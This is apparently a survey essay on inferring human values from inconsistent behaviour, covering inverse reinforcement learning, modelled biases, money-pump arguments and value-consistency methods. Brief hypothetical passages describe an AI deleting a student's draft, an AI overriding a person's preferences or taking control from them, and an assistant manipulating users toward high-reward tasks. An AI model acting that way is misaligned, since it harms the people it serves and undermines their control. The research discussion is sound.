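In one set of simulations, the person's weights changed partway through. With five features, the better of two active methods recovered and overtook random questioning within 20 questions, even when the new weights were unrelated to the old ones. With ten features and a late or drastic change, active learning did no better than random questioning, and sometimes worse, because it still chose questions based on outdated answers.

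In another set, the program assumed the wrong kind of decision process. Suppose someone thinks a patient's children should count only if the patient is young. A program that assumes a weighted sum must give children the same weight at every age, so it will be wrong about young patients, old patients or both, however many answers it gets. It may also treat a perfectly consistent person's answers as noise. When the mismatch was large, choosing questions carefully gave little or no advantage.

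Keswani and colleagues also separated two kinds of randomness:

- With response noise, the person has fixed weights but adds a random error when comparing two options, so close calls are the least predictable. The better active method still beat random questioning, even when there was a lot of noise.
- With preference noise, the person draws slightly different weights for every question. Active learning then had little or no advantage unless the noise was small.

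An official who merely slips on close calls is closer to the first case, and one whose priorities vary from day to day is closer to the second. Boerstler and colleagues point out a further difficulty, which is that close calls reveal the most about a person's weights but are also the questions on which people's answers are least stable.

All the simulated people had a utility function at any given moment, even if it later changed. So the simulations don't show what a program would learn from someone whose preferences form a stable cycle, such as Tversky's student who found his own rule reasonable.

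## Telling preferences apart from mistakes

Tversky's student gave two different accounts of the cycles in his choices. Anyone modelling his preferences has to know which one to believe, but his choices fit both. If the cycles were mistakes, he has consistent preferences that he pursues imperfectly, and one utility function can represent them, but if they weren't, his preferences conflict.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

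In reinforcement learning, a designer gives an AI system a reward function, and the system searches for the policy (a rule for what to do in every situation) that collects the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards, from a person's policy to the reward function that could have produced it. A system could instead copy the person, but *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a reward function often describes behaviour much more briefly. A reward function also still applies when circumstances change, so a car programmed with its driver's destination can find a new route when a road closes.

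Working backwards requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is noisy rationality, which makes better actions more likely:

P(action) is proportional to e^(β × value of the action)

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. With two options and a β of 1, noisy rationality is the Bradley–Terry model. Someone who chooses a salad over a burger 88% of the time values the salad 2 points more if β is 1, but only 1 point more if β is 2. A wrong guess about β is harmless because it only rescales the reward function. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that no other kind of error is harmless under noisy rationality if the aim is to recover exactly how a person ranks policies.

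People's mistakes are often not the random errors that noisily rational models assume. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A noisily rational model may predict the next cigarette well and still be wrong about what the smoker values. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), noisy rationality can fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, so a good fit doesn't show that the fitted rewards are the person's own.

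In inverse reinforcement learning, "reward" means how much a person values an outcome, not a felt signal like the disgust of the diner who ate ant larvae. De Font-Reaulx argues that the method therefore recovers a person's preferences, not the felt rewards that helped form them.

### One policy, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the person wants, and the planner turns any reward function into a policy. The planner accounts for all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. A planner and reward function are compatible with someone's behaviour if the planner, applied to that reward function, produces exactly that behaviour.

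Take the official who ranks three drug plans in a circle. The official chooses A from A and B, B from B and C, and C from C and A. Three very different pairs fit these choices perfectly:

| Explanation | Reward for the plan the official chooses | Reward for the other plan | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Makes these three choices whatever the rewards are |
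| Perfect minimiser | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward |

The maximiser's reward for a plan depends on the alternative. Plan C earns 1 when the alternative is A and 0 when it is B. The same dependence on the alternative made Maurice's holiday preferences consistent, but Maurice, unlike the maximiser, had a reason to care about what he had turned down.

A colleague would probably explain the choices differently, perhaps by saying that the official cares most about lives and chose C over A by mistake. That explanation also fits the choices, if we pair it with a planner that gets this one comparison wrong. But the official might instead care most about fairness and have chosen A over B by mistake, or care most about promises and have chosen B over C by mistake.

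Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. Watching for longer doesn't help, since the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. An AI system can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously either, because whatever it does, its loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour is at least half the worst possible loss.

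They see the theorem as an instance of the is–ought gap. The theorem resembles the case of the two diners, who predicted the same observations but disagreed about whether an argument was evidence.

### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that this favours the wrong pairs:

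1. Every compatible pair contains the whole policy, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces it. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. Each pair in the table consists of the policy and a few extra instructions, such as "give 1 for whatever the policy does". These pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.
3. A sensible pair needs more information, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper would have to include the size of this effect for every product.

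The third step is a conjecture supported by informal arguments, but simplicity has another problem that doesn't depend on it. If we reverse both the reward function and the planner in a sensible pair, the new pair predicts exactly the same behaviour, and its program is only slightly longer. So even if the sensible pair were the simplest, simplicity would give us almost no reason to prefer it to a pair in which the person wants the opposite of everything.

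A program's length depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the sensible pair was very short, but they would first have to know which pair was sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider counting a program's running time, or requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This requirement would exclude the pairs in the table, but not mixtures of them.

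### Assumptions that could settle it

What the observer lacks is a normative assumption. This is an assumption about what people want, or about what counts as a mistake, that observations can't supply. People must share many of these, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Several assumptions would narrow down the official's case:

- People are reasonably good at getting what they want. This rules out the perfect minimiser and the official with no preferences, but not the perfect maximiser.
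- The value of a plan doesn't depend on what else is on offer. This rules out the perfect maximiser, but it would also rule out Maurice's reasonable concern about cowardice.
- People can usually recognise their own mistakes. In that case we could ask the official. But when Slovic and Tversky asked people about Allais's gambles, they disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Such verdicts may be as unstable as other moral judgements.

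Another option is to examine the reasoning behind a person's choice. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player with a strong hand decides to call. She may want to win the money, and have calculated from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, but her preferences are opposite. Someone who could read her reasoning like a computer program could tell which preference she had, provided they knew which parts of it stood for "my chance of winning".

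The choice of assumptions also affects what counts as manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann define an AI system as overriding a person's reward function if it puts the person in a situation where they act badly by the standard of that function. They warn that a system that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. A system that treated someone's moral view as a planning error would have a similar reason to override it.

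### Modelling a known bias

Evans and colleagues build particular mistakes into the planner. Their simulated people can have false beliefs and can discount the future hyperbolically, so an outcome d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where a larger k means steeper discounting. A program then uses Bayes' rule to infer a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows the effect of this discounting with a gym membership. Buying it is worth −1, exercising one step later −16, and the benefits a step after that 30. Going home is worth 0. If k is 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it seems better than going home. Once the person has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. Three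 people with this same reward function can behave differently. A naive person doesn't foresee the change and pays for a gym they never use, a sophisticated person foresees it and doesn't join, and a resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises.

Evans and colleagues use a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. In one case, someone takes the shortest route to the café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way, although the other branch was closer to where they started. If the person knows the area, then under the model they are either behaving very randomly or naive about temptation. A naive person must value the café more than the doughnuts, or they wouldn't have set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the shop.

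In another case, someone reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop on the direct one. They may have foreseen that the doughnut shop would tempt them and chosen the route to avoid it. But if the noodle shop is closed and they might not have known, they may have been on their way there. The model gives each explanation a probability.

The last case has three walks. The person goes to the doughnut shop twice and takes the detour to the café once. To see how the choice of model matters, suppose that three explanations would make these walks likely to the following degrees (the numbers are made up):

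| Explanation | Two visits to the doughnut shop | One detour to the café | All three walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers doughnuts | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.0162 |
| Prefers the café, feels no temptation | 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Prefers the café, but doughnuts are tempting and the person knows it | 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.18 |

An unbiased model includes only the first two explanations. If they start with equal probabilities, the probability that the person prefers doughnuts comes out at 99%, with the detour explained by chance. If the model also gives temptation a 10% prior probability and splits the rest equally, the probability that the person prefers the café is 71%, because the detour is very hard to explain without temptation. In the full model, that probability was 59%, and it rose when Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of random behaviour.

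They compared the model with people's explanations of the same walks. When 120 people had seen earlier walks suggesting a preference for the café and knew that the walker was familiar with the area, they gave the highest ratings to explanations based on temptation. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background. This group and the model agreed on the three likeliest kinds of explanation, and both favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. For the three walks, 54% of 50 people thought the walker preferred the café, but with a margin of error of 7 points, this isn't clearly a majority.

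Agreement with human judges suggests that the model's normative assumptions match people's, but not that those assumptions are right. Evans and colleagues call for other ways to evaluate such programs. The model treats the preferences a person would have without discounting as their real ones, so a craving at the shop door counts as a bias. That seems reasonable for doughnuts, but treating the fading of the young Russian's socialist ideals as a bias would mean siding with his younger self in a moral dispute.

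Even an observer who knows exactly how someone discounts may not be able to infer what that person wants. Suppose another naive person enjoys owning a gym membership (+1), dislikes exercise (−1) and gets no benefit from it afterwards (0). As with the first person, joining is worth 1 at the start and exercising is worth −1 after paying, so the two behave identically. Without discounting, though, only the first person should exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly all environments and that unlimited data wouldn't remove it.

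### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so some researchers have tried to learn the planner from data. The theorem implies that they still need assumptions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. It also assumes either that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to rational.

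They tested this on twelve kinds of simulated people moving around mazes, including naive, short-sighted and overconfident ones. A neural network played the role of the planner. The researchers inferred each person's rewards, planned the best route for those rewards, and measured how much of the maximum true reward it would earn:

| What the method assumes about the planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
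|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67% |
| Noisily rational | 80% |
| Learned, with known rewards in some tasks | 90% |
| Learned, starting from a rational planner | 86% |
| Learned, with neither form of help | 3% |

The method in the last row predicted behaviour better than the others. It predicted 72% of the moves that perfectly rational people made in new mazes, compared with 64% for the same method with a rational starting point. But the rewards it inferred were almost useless, as we would expect from the theorem.

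Shah and colleagues were cautious about the two successful methods because a neural network only approximates planning. For perfectly rational people, an exact planner earned 98% of the maximum, while the learned planners earned 86–87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning biases. Their full results look more favorable to learning, since the same exact planner averaged only 72% across all twelve kinds of people and did very badly with some of the noisy ones.

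In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a model of the planner, using examples whose rewards are known. The network scored nearly as high as possible on Shah and colleagues' test. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, it inferred the goal as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when they were very bad. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, no method can do better on average than theirs if new behaviour comes from the same source as the training examples.

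The researchers choose the goal for a robot arm, so they know the reward. The official's case has no known reward to check against, because someone would have to decide which of the three drug choices was the mistake before labeling them with what the official really wants.

### When the model of mistakes is wrong

Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An AI system that instead attributed the delay to a weakness for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

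Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a model of human error can be almost exactly right in every situation and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. But the proof uses a contrived person who departs from the model at precisely the actions the observer sees. The expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model if, roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as some reward rises can't become more attractive again as that reward rises further.

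In another test, ten people played a game about landing a spacecraft. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash. An observer who assumed near-perfect play was wrong about where the players were trying to land, but the estimate improved steadily as the observer's model of the players came closer to how they really played.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They prove that a tiny error about how much someone discounts the future can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Suppose a person's reward function gives 900 for entering a certain place and takes away 1,000 one step later. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the two amounts cancel out, and the person acts as if neither existed. An observer who assumes 0.91 calculates 900 − 910 = −10 and expects the person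 to avoid the place. When the person doesn't avoid it, the observer infers a different reward function. The discrepancy grows with the size of the two amounts.

Hong and colleagues, however, prove that a small error about discounting does little harm. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify a single reward function if the model were right, and in the landing game the only unknown was the landing pad's position. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function. A wrong model of mistakes is therefore less dangerous when the observer already knows roughly what the person could want. An observer often knows this about someone landing a spacecraft, but less often about someone facing an open moral question.

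A bias can even help an observer who understands it to infer what a person prefers. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, which shows the observer their preference.

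### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods still have to supply the missing assumption, and they do so in different ways. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) assume that the observer knows a person's goal, and they infer what the person fails to notice. Their simulated drivers plan with a picture of the road that contains only what they attend to. A driver with a strong bias to ignore ice will drive straight over it, and an observer who assumes full attention may think that the driver doesn't mind skidding.

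In a simulation of 1,000 drivers, a bias toward ignoring traffic cones was easier to detect than a bias toward ignoring parked cars, because the danger of hitting a car makes drivers pay attention to it anyway. Distinguishing inattention from indifference also matters for moral views, since someone who never thinks about where meat comes from may order the same meals as someone who has thought about it and doesn't care. But in the moral case, unlike in the simulation, the observer doesn't know the person's goal.

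*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) deals with the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots. Some earlier methods gave less weight to every rating in a situation likely to cause bias, even ratings from people who had avoided the bias. The new method instead adjusts the assumed rationality for each response, but it still needs a way to tell which responses are biased.

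Another approach is to assume that the mistake is small. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a person who acts on a slightly wrong version of their real goal, and proves that the inferred reward then works about as well in new settings as the person's own behaviour would. This result covers someone who is a little confused about a task, but not someone whose values conflict with each other.

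Most of these methods also assume that the person doesn't change while being observed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on human error treated a person's policy as fixed, and studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning. This setting is closer to that of a person whose moral views are changing.

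## Whether inconsistent values should be made consistent

Methods for inferring what people want usually treat one of two conflicting choices as a mistake. The official who ranks three drug plans in a circle might reply that none of the comparisons was a mistake, and ask what is wrong with keeping all three. The best-known answer is the money-pump argument, which *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy, 2014) traces to the philosopher Donald Davidson and his colleagues.

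### The money pump

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the most extensive defence of the argument. In his example, a dean has three contracts on his desk:

- A: a full professorship at $5,000
- B: an associate professorship at $5,500
- C: an assistant professorship at $6,000

A candidate prefers contract C to contract A because C pays a lot more. They also prefer B to C, and A to B, because each switch brings more prestige for only slightly less money. The candidate starts with A. The dean charges $20 to swap it for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and would still pay to swap it for C.

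Gustafsson concludes that cyclic preferences are irrational. His argument has six premises:

1. Someone who prefers X to Y would give up at least some small amount to have X instead of Y.
2. Rational people predict their later choices and take them into account now.
3. What it is rational to choose at any point depends only on the options that are still open.
4. It is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free.
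5. A series of offers like the dean's is possible.
6. If someone's preferences would force them to act irrationally in any possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

Because of the last premise, the argument doesn't depend on how likely anyone is to meet such a dean. Gustafsson isn't claiming that cycles usually harm people.

### Seeing the trades coming

The candidate in the story thinks about one trade at a time. A candidate who knew the dean's whole plan would see that accepting the second trade would lead them to pay for the third, leaving them with A and $60 less. They would rather stop at C, so they would pay $20 for it and refuse the second trade. Nobody would have exploited them, because they do prefer C to A.

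To answer this objection, Gustafsson uses a pump that works on people who plan ahead. The dean makes up to three offers, and the meeting ends as soon as the candidate accepts one:

| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Candidate's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, minus $20 | B | Accept |
| Second | B | C | Accept |
| Third | C | A | Accept |

The table has to be read from the bottom up. The candidate would accept C at the third offer, so refusing the second offer leads to C. They prefer B to C, so refusing the first offer leads to B. They prefer A to B even if A costs $20, so they pay the dean at the start. Yet they could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

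Older pumps of this kind assumed that people would expect to choose rationally in the future even after acting irrationally. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids this assumption by using decisions in which each predicted choice ends the process. A candidate who thought only one step ahead would escape the second pump by refusing to pay, refusing B and taking C. A later paper, *A Universal Money Pump for the Myopic, Naive, and Minimally Sophisticated*, is aimed at both kinds of people.

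### Refusing to trade

A person with inconsistent preferences could also avoid being money-pumped by refusing every exchange. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes this objection, since anyone who can see the whole sequence of exchanges can see that refusing them all costs nothing. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that someone who never exchanges anything can't be pumped, whatever pattern their choices follow. But a rule against all exchanges would also make people turn down good ones.

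A more flexible candidate could decide at the start to keep A and then stick to that plan. The difficulty comes at the third offer, when they prefer C and nothing stops them from taking it. Gustafsson considers several ways to hold firm:

- The candidate could act against their preference. He thinks this is irrational, because the preference already takes account of everything they care about.
- They could change their preferences so that they no longer want C. This would work, but it concedes that the original preferences were at fault.
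- They could care about sticking to the plan, or about not being exploited, for its own sake. He thinks this is irrational too, because the plan was made for reasons that no longer apply.

The last reply is the most open to dispute, because it depends on judging what people may reasonably care about. For example, an official who has promised patients plan A has a good reason to refuse plan C. But then "plan C after promising plan A" is a different outcome from plan C, just as Maurice's two ways of staying at home were different outcomes. The official's preferences may therefore never have been cyclic, but the promise doesn't justify a cycle that remains once the outcomes are fully described.

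### Worse by whose standards?

Suppose someone puts the official through the second pump but takes one dose of the drug instead of $20. The official ends up with plan A and one dose fewer, which is clearly worse than plan A. But the official prefers plan A with one dose fewer to plan B, plan B to plan C, and plan C to plan A. If we follow that chain, losing the dose was an improvement. The official's preferences support both conclusions, so it isn't obvious why the official should change them because of one conclusion and ignore the other.

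An inconsistency in one preference can spread to others. Suppose someone considers an apple exactly as good as $1 and also as good as $2. They would swap $2 for an apple and the apple for $1, and could repeat this until their money ran out without making a trade they thought was bad. If enough of their other preferences are connected to apples and money, they could end up implicitly indifferent between almost all options, including becoming more consistent and becoming less so.

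People don't trust all their judgements equally. The official is probably surer that wasting a dose is bad than that plan C is better than plan A. If so, by their own standards, the official has a reason to reconsider ranking C above A. Someone who was equally sure of every judgement would not have this reason.

*Pinpointing Utility* similarly treats the wish to be consistent as a strong intuition that people have to weigh against their other intuitions. It asks, "Are we ironing out garbage inconsistencies, or losing valuable information?"

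### Which consistent ranking?

The official can break the cycle by reversing any one of the three comparisons, and each reversal gives a different ranking. All three rankings avoid the money pump, so the money-pump argument gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

The statistician Leonard Savage faced the same problem with a version of Allais's gambles. He preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But he preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000, and the two preferences conflict. To resolve the conflict, he asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million. He wouldn't, so he reversed his second preference and felt he had corrected an error.

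Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they deny that it revealed the one correct answer. Savage's third question only added another judgement to an inconsistent set. He resolved the inconsistency by trusting that judgement more than the others, and someone else could reasonably have trusted a different one.

### Gaps are easier to defend than cycles

Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic money pump works only against cycles of strict preference. Incomplete preferences therefore need a different argument.

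Suppose a donor has a plan to protect the pyramids and can't rank it against a plan to protect the giant panda. They still can't rank the two if either plan has $1,000 less. A trader offers to swap the pyramid plan for the panda plan, and then to swap the panda plan for the pyramid plan with $1,000 less. Neither swap goes against the donor's preferences, so they might accept both and lose $1,000. But they might also stop after the first swap, having only exchanged one plan for the other.

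Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor pump, and proposes one that doesn't leave the outcome to chance. The trader makes up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the process:

1. Keep the pyramid plan but pay $1,000.
2. Keep the pyramid plan but pay $2,000.
3. Switch to the panda plan.
4. Switch to the panda plan and pay $1,000.

The donor could accept or refuse the fourth offer. A cautious donor would therefore accept the third, because refusing it might lead to the panda plan with $1,000 less and can't lead to anything they prefer. They could also accept or refuse the second offer, so they accept the first, because refusing it might cost them $2,000 and can't lead to anything they prefer. They have then paid $1,000 for a plan they could have kept for free.

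Gustafsson lists ten assumptions for this argument, compared with six for cycles. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a reply by Thornley and Petersen, in which the donor refuses any option worse than one they have already turned down. After refusing the panda plan, the donor would also refuse the same plan with $1,000 less. They can therefore safely refuse all four offers.

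Gustafsson objects that an option the donor can no longer have shouldn't affect a choice between the remaining ones. But the rule never makes the donor act against a preference, because they don't prefer the panda plan with $1,000 less to the pyramid plan. The candidate in the dean's office, however, would have to turn down C despite preferring it. Resisting a money pump is therefore much easier for someone with gaps in their preferences than for someone with a cycle.

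According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, many decision theorists require only that a person could fill the gaps without contradiction. The donor meets this standard and the official doesn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that full consistency can be impractical, since working out consistent choices would take far too much computation for many utility functions.

### Is there a consistent person underneath?

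Economists face a similar question when they try to measure what is good for people. In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12, while students who had been given the mug typically wanted $7.12 for it. Being given a mug first seems a poor reason to value it twice as much, but that doesn't tell us which price is right. Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would prefer if they reasoned perfectly, an approach known as preference purification.

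Infante and colleagues argue that preference purification assumes an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a psychological shell. They imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria, whichever is displayed more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all the information ever published.

SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake would be, but these facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, SuperReasoner makes no error by choosing whichever is more prominent, as Joe does. Perfect reasoning therefore needn't produce consistent preferences. SuperReasoner could make up a ranking, but we couldn't claim that Joe had held it all along.

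Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. There, the options can be ranked by price, whatever the customer's judgement. Moral questions could be similar, except that nobody can look up the answer. If there is a fact about whether animals matter, one of two conflicting judgements about eating them can be wrong, even if nobody has a consistent inner self.

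*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes are coherent. Economists who rely only on structural rationality don't need to assume a hidden reasoner. This answers the psychological objection, but it doesn't help choose among the official's three repaired rankings, because all three are equally coherent.

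*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* points out that when someone's choices change with the context, any such method must either assume that what is good for them doesn't depend on the context or treat their choices as authoritative, but can't do both.

Infante and colleagues recommend a more modest practice they call regularisation. Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, and knows the patient's wishes only from inconsistent answers to a survey. The doctor can fit a consistent model to those answers to make a decision, without claiming that the patient really had the preferences in the model. The 2013 model of moral learning could be used in the same way. Its results would then be a reasonable basis for acting, but would not show what the person had valued all along.

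### What a preference leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as basic even when they are consistent. A preference is only an ordering of options and doesn't include the reasons behind it. Two officials might both prefer plan A to plan B, one because it saves more lives and the other because it keeps more promises. We couldn't tell from their shared preference that they would disagree about a new plan that saved lives by breaking promises.

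Much AI research, including the common methods for training chatbots on human ratings, assumes that a utility function can represent what people value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that some values have no common scale. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may be unable to rank the two.

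Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe human decisions in three steps instead of using a single utility function. People first evaluate the options separately by each of their values. They then combine these evaluations where they can and leave them separate where they can't. Finally, they choose based on the result.

In the drug example, the cycle appears only in the second step, because the official lets any two values outvote the third. The official could give up this voting rule and say that the plans can't be ranked overall. This would keep all the official's views on lives, fairness and promises, but replace the cycle with gaps in the ranking, which are much harder to exploit.

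The official would still have to choose a plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people often weigh their values against one another in a particular context, and that utility functions are useful because they are compact. A list of every comparison a person would make would be enormous and give little guidance about new situations.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are more worried about AI systems that apply one utility function across all contexts. If an assistant earns more reward for some tasks than for others, it has an incentive to manipulate its user into requesting those tasks. This incentive could disappear if the assistant did not rank different sequences of tasks against each other, but nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into large systems. They would rather align AI systems with standards suited to their roles, such as that of a good assistant, and have the people affected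 agree on those standards.

### Richer models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose "thick models of value". They argue that preference orderings mix up values with addictions, fads and social pressure, because all of these affect what people choose. Written principles, on the other hand, can be too vague. "Be helpful", for instance, doesn't settle whether a chatbot should give a student the answers to a take-home exam.

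A thick model restricts what can count as a value. It might include only things that people see as part of living well, and leave out things like wealth that they want as a means to something else. It can also represent why one value improves on another. A new value might correct an error or omission in an old one, or explain how two conflicting values fit together. For example, honesty and tact can conflict, but respect for the person you are talking to may explain when each should come first, which resolves the conflict without giving up either value. Szabo and Modgil also suggest adding "thicker" ethical information to models of moral uncertainty, through structured dialogue and argument.

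The main working example is the moral graph, which Klingefjord and colleagues (2024) introduced in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* It takes four steps to build and use:

1. Participants consider how ChatGPT should respond in a difficult situation, such as when a Christian girl is considering an abortion.
2. A language model interviews them about what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some first wanted to say "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they cared about things like whether the girl could consult trusted mentors. A "values card" describes each value.
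3. Participants compare two values and judge whether someone would become wiser in that situation by following one instead of the other. The graph records the context and the two values, with an arrow towards the wiser one.
4. An algorithm uses the arrows to find the values that the group considers wisest.

OpenAI funded the first run, which involved 500 people chosen to represent the US population, according to *OpenAI x DFT*. Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of participants agreed the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

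This is a good sign for a group decision method, but a fair process can still choose the wrong value. The arrows could also form a circle if participants judged B wiser than A, C wiser than B, and A wiser than C. An algorithm might still pick a winner, but the result would depend on how it handled circles, much as the official's ranking depended on which comparison they reversed.

Interviews with a language model could also influence the values they are meant to record. Edelman and colleagues raise this problem for written principles developed in long conversations with AI systems, where it is hard to distinguish what users really think from what they merely accept. They list how to tell moral help from subtle manipulation as an open research question. They also describe thick models of value as still mostly theoretical.

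## Methods for making inconsistent values consistent

The official who ranks three drug plans in a circle can escape the money pump by reversing any one of the three comparisons. To choose which one to reverse, the official needs further information, such as how strongly they hold each comparison, what they think of their own values, or which general principle best fits their judgements. Researchers have developed methods that use each of these kinds of information.

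### Splitting off the cycle

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, split pairwise comparisons into a ranking and a cyclic remainder. They designed the method for data such as film ratings from many viewers, but they note that one person who judges options by several criteria can also have cyclic preferences.

Suppose the official prefers plan A to B with a strength of 2, B to C with a strength of 2, and C to A with a strength of 1. In the Bradley–Terry model, a strength of 2 means choosing the preferred plan 88% of the time, and a strength of 1 means 73%. We now look for a score for each plan, so that the differences between scores come as close as possible to the strengths (in total squared error). If the official has compared every pair, there is a shortcut. We add up the strengths in a plan's favour, subtract those against it, and divide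 by the number of plans:

- Plan A: (2 − 1) / 3 = 1/3
- Plan B: (2 − 2) / 3 = 0
- Plan C: (1 − 2) / 3 = −1/3

| Comparison | Strength | Explained by the scores | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| B over C | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| C over A | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |
| Sum of squares | 9 | 2/3 | 25/3 |

The remainder is a pure cycle, equally strong at every step. It makes up 25/3 of the total of 9, or about 93%. So the official has a ranking (A, then B, then C), but it accounts for only about 7% of the total.

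Jiang and colleagues use this percentage to judge how far to trust a ranking. They don't assume that the cycle is noise, and when it is large, they see no reason to think the ranking is more informative than the cycle.

The same arithmetic works for currencies if each strength is the logarithm of an exchange rate. The scores then give the value of each currency, and the remainder measures how much a trader could gain by exchanging currencies around the loop.

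Checking options three at a time can miss longer circles when people haven't compared every pair. If the official compares A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, but never A with C or B with D, this check can't detect a circle among the four plans. The method separates these longer circles from circles of three. If nearly all the inconsistency lies in circles of three, the ranking may still be reliable for options that are far apart. For example, a donor's preferences among three similar charities might form a circle, even though the donor is sure that all three are better than a fourth.

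The method can also change a ranking that contains no circle. Suppose the official prefers A to B by 1, A to C by 1, and B to C by 4. Plan A beats both others, but the method scores A at 2/3, B at 1 and C at −5/3, so B comes first. Although the order of these preferences is consistent, their strengths aren't, because someone who prefers A to B by 1 and B to C by 4 should prefer A to C by 5. If we remove plan C, A is ahead of B again, so including the worst plan changes which plan comes first, much as the roast pig changed which meal the diner ordered.

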